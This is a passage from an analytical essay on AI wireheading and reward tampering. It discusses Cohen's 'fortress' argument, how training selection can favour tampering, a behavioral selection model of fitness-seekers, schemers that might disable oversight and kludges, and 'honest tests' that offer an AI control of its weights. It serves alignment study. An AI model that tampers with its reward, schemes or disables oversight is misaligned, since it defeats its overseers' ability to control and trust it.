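Cohen's agent forms theories about what determines its reward and chooses actions based on the reward it expects. The policies Turner discusses in *Reward is not the optimization target* needn't do either. Cohen and Turner could both be right about the agents they describe, in which case the fortress is a danger only if training produces an agent like Cohen's. The experiments with o3 suggest that capabilities training can make a model care more about its grader, but they don't show a model making long-term plans to secure its reward.

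The argument also requires that the agent have no strong innate convictions about what its reward stands for. A language model has something like convictions before anybody rewards it. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that pretraining on human text teaches a model early what people mean by words such as "helpfulness" and "honesty", and that this early understanding makes these ideas more likely to shape its motives. It can still understand the ideas without being motivated by them. A model that already took its task to be improving the world might treat the piece of paper as a trick and see no reason to test it.

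Whether the agent keeps fortifying forever also depends on how much reward it gives up to do so. In the shutdown example, a robot that has cut its risk to 0.1% per step can expect a total discounted reward of about 91 if γ is 0.99. Spending another ten unrewarded steps to cut the risk to 0.01% would lower that total to about 89, so the robot should stop. If γ is 0.999, the same ten steps raise the expected total from about 500 to about 890. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion therefore holds for an extremely patient agent, or for one that can fortify while keeping a 1 in front of the camera.

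People could also remove the reason for the fortress. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that when an AI has unintended desires that take few resources to satisfy, the danger comes from incentives that make escaping its developers' control the best way to satisfy them, not from the desires themselves. If a robot with γ at 0.99 believed its owner's promise to leave its reward alone, it would have little reason to fight. A more patient robot would want a better guarantee.

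Cohen doesn't treat the outcome as certain. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, he says the paper's conclusion follows from six assumptions, and he argues that the probability of such a catastrophe is above 35%. Even if six independent assumptions were each 84% likely, the chance that all of them hold would be only about 35%.

These objections make the fortress less likely, but they give less reason to return to a large *s*. A reward maximiser can survive competition without taking over the world's energy supply, as long as it is patient enough to keep its customers happy.

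### When training does the selecting

So far we have taken μ as given, without considering how wireheaders arise. But training by reward is itself a kind of selection, so "wireheading is unlikely" and "wireheading is selected against" may not be different claims.

Selection during training can even favor tampering. Suppose a breeder copies policies in proportion to their recorded scores, and honest work scores 0.8 while tampering scores 1. The ratio of tamperers to honest policies then grows by a quarter each generation, so tamperers that start as one in a million make up half the population after about 62 generations. This corresponds to a negative *s* in the population model. Training had a similar effect on the models that graded their own answers, strengthening their habit of awarding full marks.

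Customers pay for floors that are clean, or at least look clean, while the training algorithm responds only to the number it receives. Selection by customers and selection by training can therefore favour opposite behaviour, and training produces the μ that the market starts with. If a robot doesn't tamper because its trainers penalised tampering, the trainers selected for that behaviour, but from the customers' point of view the robot was never likely to tamper.

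So the distinction depends on which filter we mean, but it still matters. Training changes an agent's weights, and those changes remain after training stops. The CoinRun agent, for example, kept running to the right after the coin had been moved. The market doesn't change the weights of a robot that nobody retrains, so if market competition is what keeps wireheaders rare, it has to continue for them to stay rare.

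Yudkowsky guessed in 2001 that if people bred an AI by selecting for the ability to solve problems, it would end up with the goal of solving the problem set. If so, selection would itself produce the outward goal that is supposed to protect against wireheading. But a breeder can only select for problems that the test marks as solved. A program that wanted the marks would do just as well as one that wanted the solutions, unless the test never made a mistake that the program could find. A goal of solving a particular set of problems also gives no guidance once the set runs out.

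Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) proposed a more general way to think about this, called the behavioral selection model. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post, restates it. The idea is to ask which patterns of thought cause actions in training that lead to those same patterns having influence once the model is in use. The post gives three main kinds of pattern that would do well:

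- **Fitness-seekers** want to have influence after training, or want something that closely leads to it, such as reward.
- **Schemers** want influence as a means to some long-term goal, which could be almost anything.
- **Kludges** are bundles of narrower aims that happen to score well in training, such as flattering the user or hardcoding the answers to tests.

All three would do whatever training rewards most, so they would behave the same in training but differently later. A schemer might disable oversight once it had the chance. A kludge tuned to its training tasks probably wouldn't pursue reward competently in a completely new situation, so it is the least likely of the three to build a fortress.

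If all three kinds are equally fit, selection can't decide between them, but Redwood Research suggests that simplicity might. Every training task reinforces a single goal that applies everywhere. A schemer also has a single goal, but it needs extra reasoning about when to stop playing along, which training never uses and might weaken. These are guesses about how learning works, and they also favour a simple world-directed goal, provided the grader is accurate. If the grader makes mistakes, a robot that wants clean floors earns less reward than one that exploits them. Redwood Research thinks developers can narrow this gap, for example with inoculation prompting, which openly asks for the exploit during training so that using it doesn't go against instructions.

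Developers also select on purpose when they discard models that behave badly. Redwood Research discusses "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer an AI full control over its weights and training process inside an isolated container. In theory, an AI that cares only about reward in the current episode (the set of actions that share a reward) would set its reward to the maximum, even if it understood that its developers might not use it afterwards. An AI that wanted to remain in use would give up the reward and pass the test.

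If developers discard the AIs that fail such tests, or train against the failures, they may be left with AIs that are more patient or more suspicious of tests. The same kind of selection produces the fifty-to-one ratio in the population model, though there customers do the selecting rather than careful developers.

The length of an episode could limit this patience. In the shutdown example, suppose the robot values every reward in its episode equally and gives no weight to anything afterwards. Taking ten steps to secure itself is then worthwhile only if the episode has at least about 40 steps left.

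A still more short-sighted model would care only about how strongly training reinforces its current action. In basic policy-gradient training, such as REINFORCE, that depends on the return, the discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Language models usually get a single reward at the end of an episode, so every action in the episode has the same return. A model that wants a high return for one action behaves like a model that wants reward on the whole episode. Redwood Research thinks the first kind may still be safer, since taking over the world with one action would be nearly impossible.

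The follow-up post acknowledges that the behavioral selection model leaves out what an AI might conclude by reflecting on its own motives, and that this might turn out to be the main influence on them. Much of human motivation comes from culture rather than from selection among our ancestors, and AI systems may develop something similar as they gain better memory and communicate more. In that case μ could still change after a robot left the factory, for example if one robot discovered the log and told the others.

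### What should happen without rivals

The explanations make different predictions where competition is weak, as it might be for a monopolist's robots or for machines that a government office never replaces. The table shows the results of starting from the population model's long-run shares and running it for 50 generations with *s* set to zero. It also includes the possibility that agents want reward and work for it anyway.

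| If wireheading is rare because ... | Share of wireheaders at first | Share after 50 generations without competition | Effect of telling a robot that nobody can shut it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition removes wireheaders (μ = 0.01, s = 0.5) | 2% | About 41% | Little |
| Goals point outward (μ = 0.00001, s = 0.5) | 0.002% | About 0.05% | Little |
| Reward maximisers work to survive | Few visible | Depends on whether they still feel threatened | They stop working as soon as they believe it |

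The last column separates the third possibility from the other two. If competition is all that keeps wireheaders rare, ending it changes which robots exist, and that takes generations. A reward maximiser that does its job out of caution can change its behaviour in an afternoon, because only its beliefs have to change. Ending competition might not affect it, though, if its owner could still switch it off.

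The prediction for outward goals still allows some change, because even an agent with the right goals can corrupt them by mistake, and without competition nothing removes the agents that do. Tomasik expects AI systems to protect their goals more carefully than most people do and to store them digitally with error correction, which would keep μ very low. Exact copying also weakens the test. If a company freezes a model and copies it perfectly, no new wireheaders ever arise in either of the first two rows. The increase could come only from systems that keep learning or from new training runs.

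People can still object to wireheading when competition is weak. Yampolskiy notes that laws and social pressure have long restrained alcohol and drug abuse. He also suggests that much of the objection to human wireheads is economic, and would weaken if machines supplied almost unlimited wealth. A rich society might therefore lower *s* for people without changing what they want. If most people's goals are directed at the world, few would choose to wirehead.

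Competition can also encourage forged rewards, because a forgery can be useful. Forged banknotes buy real goods, and a forged degree can lead to a real job. Likewise, a model that fakes its test scores may win customers from an honest rival, at least until they notice. In such cases, less competition would make forgery rarer.

### Goals are not feelings

A productive agent's goal determines which outcomes it chooses, but not how it feels. A robot that wants clean floors and refuses every false reward might be happy or miserable, or it might feel nothing. Someone may nurse a sick parent for years out of love and be unhappy for most of that time. And a reward maximiser with a perfect log might get no pleasure from it.

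Competition affects feelings only through their effects on behaviour. If two robots clean equally well but one suffers, both leave the same number of copies, and the suffering persists. So a world of productive agents that never wirehead could be very good or very bad, depending on what the agents feel.

Writers disagree about whether happiness would help or hinder an agent that has to compete. Yampolskiy quotes an anonymous writer who thinks wireheads "could be more active and more productive" than other people, because pleasure and motivation are closely linked. On this view, even someone who didn't value happiness would have a practical reason to want it.

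Tomasik draws nearly the opposite point from Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). People who value pleasures that no longer help them survive or gain power would be at a disadvantage against a competitor species that doesn't value such pleasures. Competition would then select against enjoyment itself, as well as against idle wireheads.

These claims conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different ways of feeling good. Suppose a person gets 3 units of pleasure from working and 1 from resting. If a treatment adds 10 to both, work gives 13 and rest gives 11, so the person has as much reason to work as before and may have more energy for it. If an electrode instead delivers 10 whatever the person does and drowns out all other pleasure, work and rest both give 10, and a person who cared only about pleasure would have no reason to choose work over rest.

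The anonymous writer's claim is plausible for the first kind of happiness, though Yampolskiy cites no experiment that tests it. Olds's rats had something closer to the second kind, except that they had to press a lever for it. They were extremely active, but the activity didn't help keep them alive. Bostrom's point applies to pleasures that take time away from work, which lower an agent's chances of surviving competition even if they make its life worth living.

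Selection could therefore favour happy workers or joyless ones, depending on how happiness affects their output. The refusal argument also gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. Omohundro's chess machine refuses to fake its wins because faking them would mean winning fewer real games, and this reasoning holds whether the machine loves chess, hates it or has no experience of playing.
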